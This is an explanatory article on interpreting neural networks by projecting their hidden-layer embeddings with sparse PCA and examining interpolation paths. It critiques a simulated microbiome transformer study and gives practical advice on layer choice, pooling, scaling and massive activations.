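# Explaining a deep network through its embeddings: sparse PCA projections and interpolation between samples

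## Hidden representations and what a global explanation is

Embedding visualisation explains a trained neural network through the numbers it computes between input and output. An analyst runs many inputs through the network, records these internal numbers for each one, and plots the inputs as points in a plane, so that inputs with similar internal numbers tend to lie close together. Computer vision researchers adopted the practice in the early 2010s, and others have since applied it to language models, medical images and biology. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) demonstrates one version on simulated microbiome data. It plots the samples using sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which builds each axis from a small number of the network's neurons, and then examines what changes along the line between two samples.

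### From input to class score

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before it. For one common type of layer, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the output of neuron *j* in layer *l* as

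$$a_j^{(l)} = \max\Big(0,\; b_j^{(l)} + \sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, a_k^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

where $a_k^{(l-1)}$ is the output, or activation, of neuron *k* one layer earlier. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the final outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible.

One of their networks classifies handwritten digits. It takes a 28 × 28 greyscale image as a list of 784 numbers. The first hidden layer turns that list into 1,000 activations, the next three each turn the previous layer's 1,000 activations into another 1,000, and the last layer produces ten numbers, one per digit. Each of the four intermediate vectors depends only on the learned parameters and the vector before it, so each is a new description of the same image. A layer's activations for a given input are that layer's representation of the input.

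An embedding is the single vector that stands for one sample. In the digit network, the 1,000 activations of a hidden layer form one vector per image. Other designs, such as the transformers behind current language models, compute a vector for each word or time step, and the analyst has to combine them. Some authors instead use "embedding" for the function that produces the vectors, and others use it for the two-dimensional plot.

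The last step of a classifier is usually much simpler than the rest. Dalhousie University's *Principles of Representation Learning*, a course text, splits a network into a function that produces the representation and a simple predictor, or head, that sits on top. The layer that feeds this output head is the penultimate layer. A linear head gives each class *c* a score, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* writes out as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

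$$o_c = \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{z} + b_c$$

Here **z** is the embedding from the penultimate layer and $o_c$ is the logit of class *c*. The softmax converts the logits to probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

This simplicity puts a demand on the layers below. The network prefers class A to class B exactly when

$$(\mathbf{w}_A - \mathbf{w}_B)\cdot \mathbf{z} + (b_A - b_B) > 0$$

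and the points where the left side equals zero form a flat boundary: a line if **z** has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, a hyperplane if it has more. Two classes are linearly separable when some flat boundary has all of one class on one side and all of the other on the opposite side. Suppose that the healthy samples filled a disc in the penultimate layer and the diseased samples formed a ring around it. No choice of weights in the head could then label every sample correctly, because no straight line divides a disc from its ring. The earlier layers must do whatever bending is necessary, and training pushes them to do it, since every sample on the wrong side of a boundary adds to the error.

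Sankaran gives this as the reason to expect cleaner class separation in a network's embeddings than in its inputs. For the same reason, a map of the penultimate layer that separates the training classes cleanly should not impress us much. It confirms that training worked, which we already knew from the network's accuracy. A less accurate network also need not separate the classes as cleanly. When Rauber and colleagues mapped a network that classified 78.7% of its test photographs correctly, the classes overlapped heavily in the middle of the plot, and most of the errors lay there.

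### Global and local explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text, where a local method scores each word in one document by its contribution to the prediction. A hotel owner could use these scores to learn which phrases caused the model to classify a particular review as negative.

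A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over many inputs. Sankaran's example comes from work by Coenen and colleagues in 2019 on BERT, an early transformer language model. They collected sentences containing the word "fair", took the vector that BERT computed for that word in each sentence, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The points clustered by the word's meaning: legal ("fair use"), mathematical ("fair coin") and civic ("world's fair"). This pattern is visible only across many sentences, and the plot cannot show which neighbouring words determined the position of any one point.

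A global map can show which cases deserve a local explanation, such as points that lie far from others of their class. In the digit map of Rauber and colleagues, one image of a 3 lay beside the cluster of 5s, and the network had labelled it a 5. The digit was ambiguous to the human eye as well. A point's position may therefore hint at an error, but it does not fully explain it.

### A map of 500 samples

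Suppose an analyst has 500 samples and a network whose penultimate layer has 128 neurons. The embeddings form a table of 500 rows and 128 columns, and each row is a point in 128-dimensional space. A projection maps each row to a much shorter list of coordinates, here two, while preserving as much of the arrangement of the points as possible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with weighted sums. It first subtracts from each column its average, so that the cloud of points sits around zero. It then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, which is the first principal component, and after that the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. Each component consists of 128 component weights, one per neuron. A sample's coordinate on a component is its score:

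$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{128} v_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron *j* for sample *i*, $\bar z_j$ is that neuron's average over the 500 samples, and $v_j$ is its component weight. Take a component with weight 0.8 on neuron 3, weight 0.6 on neuron 90 and zero on all the others. A sample whose activations on those neurons lie 2 and 1 above average has a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Ordinary PCA almost never produces a component this tidy, because it spreads some weight over practically every neuron. Sparse PCA forces most of the weights to zero, at some cost in the spread that the component captures, and the analyst can then trace an axis back to a handful of neurons.

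The plot has 500 points, with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. It reduces 64,000 numbers to 1,000, so two samples that touch in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The analyst then colours the points by class, say blue for healthy and orange for diseased. The projection was computed without the class labels, so if blue gathers on the left and orange on the right, that arrangement was present in the activations, although the labels helped shape those activations during training.

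Metadata is everything recorded about a sample other than the network's input, such as its class, hospital, instrument and date of collection. The analyst can recolour the same points by each of these. If most of the diseased samples came from one hospital, the plots coloured by class and by hospital may look nearly identical, and points that appear to be grouped by disease may instead be grouped by hospital.

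One question is whether the network separates the classes more cleanly than the raw data, meaning the inputs before any learned transformation. Answering it requires a second map, made from the inputs themselves. Rauber and colleagues scored their digit maps by finding each point's six nearest neighbours in the plot and counting the share that belonged to the same class. On 2,000 test images, this share averaged 89.12% for the raw pixels, 83.78% for the network's last hidden layer before training, with random weights, and 98.36% for the same layer after training. Training improved the separation, but most of it was already present in the pixels.

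The other question is what changes along a path between two samples. With embeddings $\mathbf{z}_a$ and $\mathbf{z}_b$, the points of a straight interpolation path are

$$\mathbf{z}(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{z}_a + t\,\mathbf{z}_b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and the analyst looks up the real samples that lie closest to the path, in order. If their curves flatten steadily from one end to the other while their maximum values jump about, flatness is a candidate for something that the network represents as a matter of degree. The maximum, at least in this direction, is not.

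### How such maps developed

The early maps relied on t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008 in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It places every sample on a two- or three-dimensional map and moves the points until close neighbours in the original space are also neighbours on the map. Unlike PCA, it does not compute the coordinates as weighted sums, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

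Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, applied t-SNE to a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using images outside the training set. They expected those categories to separate near the output and considered this "not very interesting", so they coloured the points by broader groupings, such as indoor and outdoor, which the training labels did not spell out. A late hidden layer showed clear clusters of these groupings, while the first pooling layer and two sets of hand-designed image features did not. The clusters appeared again on a separate collection of scene photographs. This is better evidence than a plot of the trained classes, although the researchers judged the maps by eye. In a supporting numerical test, a linear classifier on the same late layer reached 86.9% on a benchmark of object categories for which the network had not been trained, against 84.3%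 for the best earlier method.

A year later, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy laid out 50,000 photographs according to the 4,096 activations a network computed for each. He noted that 4,096 dimensions cannot be shown exactly in two, and in one version he drew red borders between neighbouring photographs whose full vectors were far apart. In January 2015, Olah's *Visualizing Representations* described the approach as already fairly common.

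*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) made it routine to explore embeddings visually. It introduced a web application in which a user loads a table of embeddings, picks a metadata column to colour the points, and clicks on a point to list its nearest neighbours. The application offered PCA and t-SNE, and also let users define their own axis by typing two searches. The program averages the points that match each search and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction. In a collection of email phrases, such an axis showed a regular relationship between phrases that end in a full stop and those that end in an exclamation mark. Smilkov and colleagues built this feature because the individual coordinates of an embedding, unlike the columns of a table of gene measurements, usually mean nothing, so users have to find directions that do.

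Around the same time, Rauber and colleagues showed that a map could lead to a testable finding. In a network trained on photographs of house numbers, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and one of light digits on a dark background. They reasoned that this distinction was of no use for reading digits, so they filtered the images to keep only the edges and trained again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for a plain network and by 0.65 for a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The second gain is small, and they point out that the convolutional layers already did something close to the filtering.

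Activation atlases were the most ambitious of the nonlinear maps. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) ran one million images through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and kept the activations at one random position in each. The researchers laid these out with UMAP, which serves a similar purpose to t-SNE, then drew a grid over the result and averaged the activations within each cell. For each cell, they generated an image that would produce roughly that average, so the map shows what the network responds to as well as which photographs it groups together. In the region that supports the label "great white shark", they noticed something like the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's label to great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each,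 and about two in five attempts produced the intended error.

The same article acknowledges weaknesses in the technique. The layout depends heavily on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. Carter and colleagues traced attractive paths across the map, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but warned that they had drawn these in the flattened picture and did not know how they ran in the original space. An atlas also loses the way in which activations combine. They suspected that matrix factorisation might help with this, but did not know how.

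PCA and sparse PCA are both matrix factorisations, and they remove the difficulty with paths. Because a score is a weighted sum, a point a third of the way from one embedding to another is also a third of the way between their scores, so a straight path in 128 dimensions stays straight on the page. The analyst can place a new sample on an existing map with the same formula, and can see from the weights which neurons make up an axis. Linear methods never went out of use. The Embedding Projector included PCA from the start, and Coenen and colleagues used it on BERT. Sankaran's sparse PCA also limits each axis to a short list of neurons. Researchers working on large language models seek sparsity with sparse autoencoders instead. These are small auxiliary networks that learn many directions and rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them.

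A linear projection plots each sample using two weighted sums of its embedding coordinates, so it cannot unroll a curved arrangement. Classes that a hyperplane separates perfectly in 128 dimensions may still overlap in the plot if the direction that separates them is not among the directions of greatest spread.

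## A simulated microbiome study that used both steps

Because Sankaran simulated his data, he knows the rule that divides healthy from diseased participants and can compare the network's map with it. The data imitate a study of the microbiome, the community of microbes living in or on the body, in which participants give a sample every day for two months. A health check at the end places each participant in the healthy or the disease group. A biologist would want to know how the two groups' microbiomes differed over the two months, for example whether a protective species was scarcer in those who fell ill.

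The article Sankaran posted in May 2024 used 500 simulated participants. His revision that August added runs with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 participants, which made the results less clear-cut.

### Generating the participants

Each simulated participant's data is a table of 50 time points by 144 species, or 7,200 abundances. Sankaran built these tables from 25 community trajectories, each describing how all 144 species change over time in one type of community. Within a community, a species has a 70% chance of staying close to zero and a 10% chance each of rising, falling or blooming. A blooming species rises sharply for a short time and then drops back, sometimes more than once. On average, about 43 of the 144 species rise, fall or bloom in a given community.

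A participant's data are a blend of the 25 communities:

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} \theta_{ik}\,\mathbf{C}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{C}_k$ is the trajectory of community *k*, and the weights $\theta_{ik}$ are random and non-negative and sum to one. One participant might be 60% community 4 and 30% community 11, with traces of the others.

The diagnosis depends only on these weights. Sankaran grouped the participants into 24 clusters with k-means, which assigns each participant to the nearest cluster centre. He then labelled 12 randomly chosen clusters healthy and the other 12 diseased. Participants with similar blends therefore tend to share a diagnosis, although no community is harmful in itself.

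He calls the resulting link between data and class highly nonlinear. For example, if three clusters sit in a row and the random draw makes them healthy, diseased and healthy, no single threshold along the row separates the classes. In the full simulation, the healthy participants occupy 12 cells scattered among 12 diseased ones, and the border between the classes consists of many flat pieces that meet at angles, whereas a linear classifier has only one flat boundary.

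A linear model of the raw abundances should still beat guessing comfortably. The 25 community weights sum to one, which leaves 24 free dimensions. Barring an unlucky alignment of the 24 cluster centres, a single hyperplane in that space can separate the healthy centres from the rest, whichever clusters were drawn as healthy. Its errors occur among participants farther from the centres. The abundances are weighted sums of the communities, so a linear rule on the weights generally has an equivalent linear rule on the abundances.

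The timing of blooms may add a second difficulty. Sankaran notes in a caption to his example curves that samples of the same type can bloom at different times. The equation above does not allow for this, since every participant shares the same $\mathbf{C}_k$. If the timing does vary, a rule tied to particular days will miss some blooms.

### What the classifiers achieved

The network is a transformer, which repeatedly recombines a sequence of vectors so that each one reflects its context. Sankaran treated each time point as a word and the whole series as a sentence, which makes the diagnosis resemble sentiment classification. He used the architecture of the 2019 language model GPT-2, but set the input width to 144 to match the number of species and halved the number of layers to six because his samples were small. At each sample size, he trained the network on three quarters of the participants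 for 70 passes through the data and kept the rest for testing.

He compared it with simpler models, including sparse logistic regression, which predicts the class from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights so that most of them become zero. He fitted the regression once to the 7,200 original abundances and once to two summaries per species, 288 numbers in all. One summary is the slope of a straight line fitted to the series. The other is meant to measure curvature, but the printed formula squares the change between the day before and the day after each time point, so a steep series scores highly even if it is straight.

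The table gives the share of participants outside the training data whom each model classified correctly.

| Model | 500 participants | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse logistic regression, original data | 78.0% | 81.0% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Transformer, original data | 86.4% | 76.0% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Sparse logistic regression, trend and curvature | 87.8% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.5% |

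With 500 participants, the transformer's accuracy came within 1.4 percentage points of that of a regression whose inputs Sankaran had designed with the true mechanism in mind, a gap of fewer than two people in the 125-person test set. For Sankaran, the main attraction of deep learning here is that the network found useful features without anyone specifying them. The network also classified every training participant correctly, so it had fitted even what was peculiar to them.

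With 1,000 participants, the transformer fell ten points to 76.0%, five points below the regression on the original data. Sankaran doesn't explain the drop. The random choice of 250 test participants would typically move the figure by about three points, so it is an unlikely cause. A single failed training run is also an unconvincing explanation, because a second transformer, trained to predict each participant's prominent communities as well as the diagnosis, dropped from 84.8% to 73.2% at the same sample size. Perhaps that simulated data set was harder for this kind of network. Sankaran writes that performance keeps improving with larger samples, but the transformer gained only 1.3 points between 500 and 10,000 participants.

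He suspects that between 10% and 15% of errors are unavoidable for any classifier, since about that many remain even with features chosen to suit the mechanism. This would be puzzling if the blending equation were the whole mechanism, because the abundances would normally determine the weights, and the weights determine the class. Blooms that vary from one participant to the next could explain these errors.

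The regressions also show an instability that could affect sparse PCA. With 500 participants, the regression on the original data used only 37 of its 7,200 inputs. When Sankaran fitted it to two separate parts of the data, the two fits had just two inputs in common. The regression on summaries used 50 inputs, and 18 of them appeared in both fits. Neighbouring days carry almost the same information, so the penalty may select different ones in each fit. Sparse PCA also selects among near-duplicates, so its short list of neurons could change just as easily. Sankaran judged the regression on summaries more interpretable despite its extra inputs, because it was more accurate and stable and because biologists already think in terms of trends and curvature.

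### The two maps

For the maps, Sankaran used the transformer trained on the 500-participant data. He first arranged the raw data as a table with one row per participant and 7,200 columns, scaled it, and applied sparse PCA. He then plotted each participant's scores on the top two components and coloured the points by diagnosis. The classes generally overlapped.

He then repeated the procedure with the transformer's embeddings, again one row per participant. Healthy and diseased participants separated more clearly than in the raw data, and the top two components captured more of the total variance. He expected the separation because the output head was linear.

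Sankaran compares the two plots by eye and reports no measure of separation, so it is hard to say how much clearer the separation was. Sparse logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary, classified 78.0% of new participants correctly from the raw abundances. Much of the class information was therefore available to a linear model, but the plot of the raw data showed too little of it because it did not lie along the top two components.

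Another problem is that the embedding map seems to include the 375 participants used for training, since Sankaran describes a table with a row for every participant. The network classified all 375 correctly, so their embeddings must be linearly separable even if it only memorised them. A map of only the 125 held-out participants would have been a better test.

Sankaran leaves several settings out of the article:

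- the layer that supplied the embeddings
- the length of each embedding
- how he combined the 50 time points into one vector per participant
- the sparsity penalty
- whether he fitted more components than the two he plotted

He refers readers to a public repository for the code, notebooks and intermediate outputs. The article's printed code for the second transformer lays the last layer's 50 vectors end to end, giving 50 × 144 = 7,200 numbers per participant. In his course notes, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Sankaran (2026) instead averages a language model's final-layer vectors over all the words of a text. Averaging the microbiome vectors would blur the timing of a bloom, which laying them end to end would preserve. Readers need to know which method he used to reproduce the map.

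### The path from participant 110 to participant 378

To see what the embeddings encode, Sankaran narrowed the analysis to species 21. He likens this to the BERT study of the word "fair", with a species in place of the word. He applied sparse PCA to the part of the embeddings associated with species 21 and chose two participants, numbers 110 and 378. He drew a straight line between them in the embedding space itself, highlighted the participants near it, and plotted their original abundance curves for species 21. Because these curves came from the data set, he did not need a decoder to generate artificial ones.

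The phrase "associated with species 21" is unclear. The printed code gives each time point a vector of 144 coordinates, as many as there are species, so he may have taken coordinate 21 at each of the 50 time points. That would give 50 numbers per participant, enough for a two-dimensional map, whereas averaging over time first would leave only one. But after six layers, coordinate 21 need not describe only species 21. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so coordinate 21 may keep some of the original signal, mixed with information about the other 143 species.

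Along the line, the peaks and valleys of the curves became less pronounced. Sankaran takes this as a sign that the network has learned to distinguish curves with different trajectory properties, which he describes as a subtle feature related to disease by design. He adds that the network appropriately ignores some visually prominent features unrelated to disease, such as a curve's maximum value.

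The first claim is a reasonable reading of one path, but the claim about the maximum goes too far. In the simulation, disease depends on the community weights, which determine both the height and the shape of the species 21 curve, so nothing in the design makes the maximum irrelevant. A feature can also vary irregularly along one line and steadily along another, so a path between another pair of participants might have sorted the curves by height. Sankaran does not say why he chose participants 110 and 378, whether their diagnoses differed, or how close to the line a participant had to be.

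Sankaran also examines species 21 with integrated gradients, a local explanation technique. It starts from a reference input, moves gradually towards a participant's actual data, and adds up how strongly each abundance affects the predicted class probability along the way. For participant 6, the most important stretches were the first ten time points and a valley around time point 20. Raising the abundance in that valley made the correct class more probable for participant 6 but less probable for participant 63, who belongs to the opposite class. Sankaran infers that deeper valleys around time point 20 seem to be associated with health, but warns that the pattern may not hold for everyone.

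This fits the path, where valleys also changed, but it is weak support. As Sankaran notes, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that such explanations can look much the same for a trained network and one with random weights.

### The limits he states

Sankaran considers embedding maps too unspecific to explain individual predictions. He writes that the embeddings are hard to interpret because each results from many nonlinear updates in which any time point can affect any other. The method also uses only the model and its data, so it lacks an expert's vocabulary. In the microbiome study, he himself had to look at the curves and supply the idea of flattening.

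For real data, where nobody knows the generating rule, he recommends follow-up experiments that intervene directly on the candidate features. He also argues that a general-purpose explanation method should pass tests on synthetic data and ablation tests before researchers study it with users. An ablation test removes the supposedly important information and checks whether performance suffers. He tested his own maps on synthetic data but reports no ablation of the components.

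In later notes, Sankaran is more sceptical about using the approach on large language models. He writes that applying PCA or UMAP to activations is "not so useful at the scale of modern LLMs", because their training data contain far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. He cites a GPT-3 layer with about 12,000 dimensions and recommends sparse autoencoders instead. The microbiome network is a much easier case, with 25 underlying communities, 144 coordinates per time point and two classes.

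## Extracting the representations

Both of Sankaran's maps start from a table with one row per participant. Building the table for the embeddings involves several choices, including which layer to use, how to combine time points and how to scale the values. Each choice can change the resulting map.

### From a trained network to a table

The analyst first freezes the network's trained weights so that every sample passes through the same version of the network. Dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero on each pass during training, must also be off. Otherwise, a sample that went through twice would get two different embeddings. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, `model.eval()` turns dropout off. It also makes batch normalisation use stored averages, so that a sample's activations don't depend on the other samples in its batch.

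Take 500 samples with 50 time steps each, and a network whose last hidden layer gives 64 activations per time step. A short program collects the table:

```python
model.eval()
rows, ids = [], []
with torch.no_grad():
    for x, sample_id in loader:
        z = model.backbone(inputs_embeds=x).last_hidden_state  # batch x 50 x 64
        rows.append(z.mean(dim=1))                             # batch x 64
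        ids.extend(sample_id)
Z = torch.cat(rows)                                            # 500 x 64
```

The list of identifiers is easy to forget. Loading code often shuffles the samples, so without an identifier for each row the analyst can't join the table to the metadata. Joining by row order instead would raise no error but would colour the points wrongly.

The analyst should also note where in the network the representations come from. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) records activations at six points in every transformer layer, before and after each of its two main parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, the outputs of these two parts formed clearly separate groups. If a table mixed them, the resulting map would group the rows by recording point, whatever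 the samples were.

### Early, middle or penultimate layer

The penultimate layer is the natural choice for questions about a classifier's decisions because it feeds the output head. However, training forces it to separate the training classes. The labels constrain a middle layer less directly, so it may keep distinctions that the head does not need. An early layer stays close to the input and is useful mainly for comparison. In the microbiome network, its vector for day 20 would mostly describe the abundances on that day.

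Several studies of general-purpose models found that intermediate layers often work better than the final one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a large set of text tasks, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 text models on 13 datasets and found a less regular pattern. In classification tasks, 42.2% of runs performed best in the first third of the network, while tasks that compare two sentences more often did best in the middle or late layers. Across 383 comparisons on encoder models, using the labels to pick the best layer gave a modest average improvement of 3.00 percentage points over the last layer. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) found no single best depth for video and multimodal models, and in some comparisons the model's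 default output beat every layer.

These studies measure how well embeddings from a pretrained model work for a new task. An analyst explaining a network trained on their own labels has a different aim, and should start with the penultimate layer and add one or two earlier ones for comparison. It is best to choose the layers before colouring the points by class, because if a dozen are available, one may show attractive clusters by luck.

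### Combining the time steps

The network above produces a 500 × 50 × 64 array, or 1.6 million numbers, which can be flattened into a table in several ways.

| Method | Resulting table | Order in time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the time steps | 500 × 64 | Lost |
| Keep one summary or final vector | 500 × 64 | Only what the network has carried into that vector |
| Lay the time steps end to end | 500 × 3,200 | Kept |
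| Give every time step its own row | 25,000 × 64 | Kept, as a path for each sample |

Averaging is simple and keeps one column per neuron. But the activations (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6) both average 1.5, so an early bloom and a late one can look identical. Some information about timing may survive if the network has neurons that respond specifically to early blooms.

A summary token is an extra vector added to the sequence, whose output represents the whole input. BERT introduced the idea as the class token. It works only if the network can gather information at that position and has been trained to do so. In causal models such as GPT-2, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested a trainable summary token at the start of the input to Llama-3.2-3B, where it could not draw on any of the text. On a scale where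 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.301 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other. With the last token, which can draw on the entire text, it scored 0.853 and 0.866.

In the same experiment, averaging gave 0.864 and 0.851, about as good as the last token. But for a document-retrieval model built on Gemma 3, *M3DR* (2025) reports a ranking score of 49.31 with the last token and 35.85 with averaging. The best layer also depends on the pooling method. In Batra and colleagues' runs, averaged embeddings worked best in the first third of the network 61.1% of the time, while class tokens worked best in the last third 66.8% of the time.

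For a classifier, the safest rule is to extract whatever the output head receives. If the head takes the 50 vectors laid end to end, as in Sankaran's printed code for his second transformer, then training has made the classes linearly separable in that long vector. Training doesn't require the average of the 50 vectors to separate them. However, the table of long vectors has 3,200 columns and 500 rows, so PCA has many more weights to estimate than it would with the averages, and each weight belongs to one neuron at one time step.

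Giving each time step its own row avoids pooling. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) did this with a network that controls a simulated mouse limb. The researchers stacked every time step of every clip as a row of 512 activations, ran PCA, and kept three components. They then regrouped the scores by clip, so that each clip became a curve in three-dimensional space.

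### Centring and scaling

PCA looks for directions of large spread, so a neuron with a wide range has an advantage whatever it represents. Suppose neuron 1 has a standard deviation of 10, neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Their covariance matrix, and the same matrix after dividing each neuron by its standard deviation, are

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 5\\ 5 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

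Without scaling, the first component has weights of about 0.999 on neuron 1 and 0.050 on neuron 2, and accounts for 99% of the variance. It is essentially neuron 1, and reflects neuron 2 only to the extent that the two are correlated. After scaling, both weights are 0.71 and the component accounts for 75% of the variance.

Scaling every neuron is therefore a sensible default when ranges differ for no known reason, but it can do harm. A neuron that rarely responds has a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the neuron's noise to the same scale as the other activations. If a neuron never responds, its standard deviation is zero and the analyst has to drop it. Scaling also removes differences in range, which may be informative because the output head uses the unscaled activations. Making maps with and without scaling takes little work, and the reader should know if the classes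 separate in only one of them.

There are two other ways to scale the activations. *PRISM* (2026) centres each layer and divides it by a single number, which makes layers comparable without changing the PCA directions within a layer. Dividing each sample's vector by its norm, or length, removes differences in overall strength but keeps the pattern across neurons. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks whether the first component mostly reflects the norm by correlating the two, then repeating the PCA on vectors of equal length. If the structure in the projection disappears, the first component mostly reflected the norm.

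Centring is less controversial. If the cloud of points lies far from zero, the first component of PCA without centring tends to point from zero to the middle of the cloud. The analyst should therefore centre the data when comparing samples with one another. Ning and colleagues skip centring because they want to keep the position of the origin.

### Massive activations

Large transformers often do have neurons with such a wide range. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined LLaMA2-7B on short sentences and found at most four enormous values among some 40,000 activations in a layer. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The enormous values appeared in the same two neurons each time, at the first token (a word or piece of a word) and at the first full stop or line break. The team loosely defines a massive activation as a value above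 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In most of the models they examined, such values appear suddenly in an early layer, stay nearly constant, and shrink in the last few layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, have since traced their appearance in six models to a single input channel of one feed-forward network.

The model depends on these four values, but they carry little information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each value with its average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. An analyst should therefore lose little by leaving these values out of a map.

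Leaving massive activations in the data can ruin the PCA. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ran PCA on the middle layers of several language models, with one row per token. The table gives the share of variance explained by the first component.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
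| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem for GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps for Qwen, where large values also occur at other positions. Filtering by norm is more general. In Qwen3-8B, a related model, the first component's share at one layer fell from 99.71% to 2.91% after removing the 0.80% of activation vectors whose norm exceeded five times the median. The share also varies with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 92.95% at layer 12 and 11.09% at layer 23, the last layer.

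Delisle and Tan did not pool their tokens. If tokens are averaged, a value of 2,600 at the first token adds 52 to the average of a 50-token text and 26 to that of a 100-token text, in a neuron whose other activations are mostly below 1. The first component would then probably sort the texts largely by length. Using texts of equal length helps, because centring removes a constant, but the values are not quite constant. Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 141 for the largest one. Averaging over 50 tokens reduces this to 2.8, which is still well above the roughly 0.3 by which a typical activation varied before any averaging. It is better to remove these tokens before pooling.

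Image models have a similar problem. DINOv2, an image transformer from Meta, cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that the vectors for some patches in uniform areas had very large norms and held little information about their own part of the picture. The remedy was to add registers, which are extra blank tokens that the network can use for internal computation. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, the first component's share was 96.19% in DINOv2 without registers and 4.00% with them. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, is trained with registers, which the analyst should leave out when averaging over patches.

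A small network trained from scratch, like the microbiome one, may have no massive activations. Listing the largest value in each row takes a minute and shows whether it has any.

### Choosing the samples that set the axes

A projection has parameters of its own: the averages, the standard deviations and the component weights. The analyst should estimate all of them on one set of samples and then apply them unchanged to the others:

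$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_j v_j\,\frac{z_{\text{new},j}-\bar z_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\bar z_j$, $\sigma_j$ and $v_j$ come from the fitting set. With Sankaran's 500 participants, the simplest plan is to fit the projection on the 375 used to train the network and project the other 125 onto the same axes, in a different colour or a separate panel. Refitting for each group could rotate or flip the axes, so the two groups would not be comparable. Ning and colleagues also reuse a fitted PCA, with fixed axis limits, when they compare experimental conditions.

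When patients supply repeated measurements, the analyst has to split the data by patient before training. Suppose 100 patients supply five samples each, and the analyst randomly assigns three quarters of the samples to fitting and the rest to testing. About 76 of the patients will then have samples in both sets, and a held-out point may land in the right cluster merely because the same patient's other samples helped to train the network. The 50 time steps of one participant must stay together for the same reason.

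The fitting set also determines which differences the axes can show. Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *P3CA*, demonstrate this with vision foundation models, large image encoders that others reuse for many tasks. Such an encoder gives a vector for every patch of an image. The usual map applies PCA to all the patches and turns the top three scores into red, green and blue. P3CA, short for position-prompted PCA, lets the user mark a region Ω first. It centres and normalises the vectors with statistics from that region alone, computes

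$$\Sigma_\Omega = \frac{1}{|\Omega|-1}\sum_{p\in\Omega} u_p u_p^{\top}$$

where $u_p$ is the normalised vector of patch *p*, and takes the three directions of greatest variance. It then projects every patch in the image onto them.

The global map of a photograph of puppies, encoded with DINOv3, separated the animals from the background but mixed up the parts of their faces. Fitting the projection to an ear, a muzzle or a whole face made the variance within that region 8 to 14 times as large as under the global projection. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because the method picks the directions that vary most in the chosen region and rescales the neurons to fit that region.

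A test on bowel tissue is more convincing. Jamzad and colleagues fixed the projections, then trained a simple linear classifier on the three scores, each time leaving out one of nine patients for testing. With the encoder GigaPath, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) for smooth muscle was 49.19% from the global projection and 84.04% from a projection fitted on a matching region. A projection fitted on the other marked region gave 48.35%. The encoder had represented the tissue type, but the three global components did not capture it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same criticism of PCA more generally, arguing that much of the interesting information depends on region or context and is not captured by overall variance.

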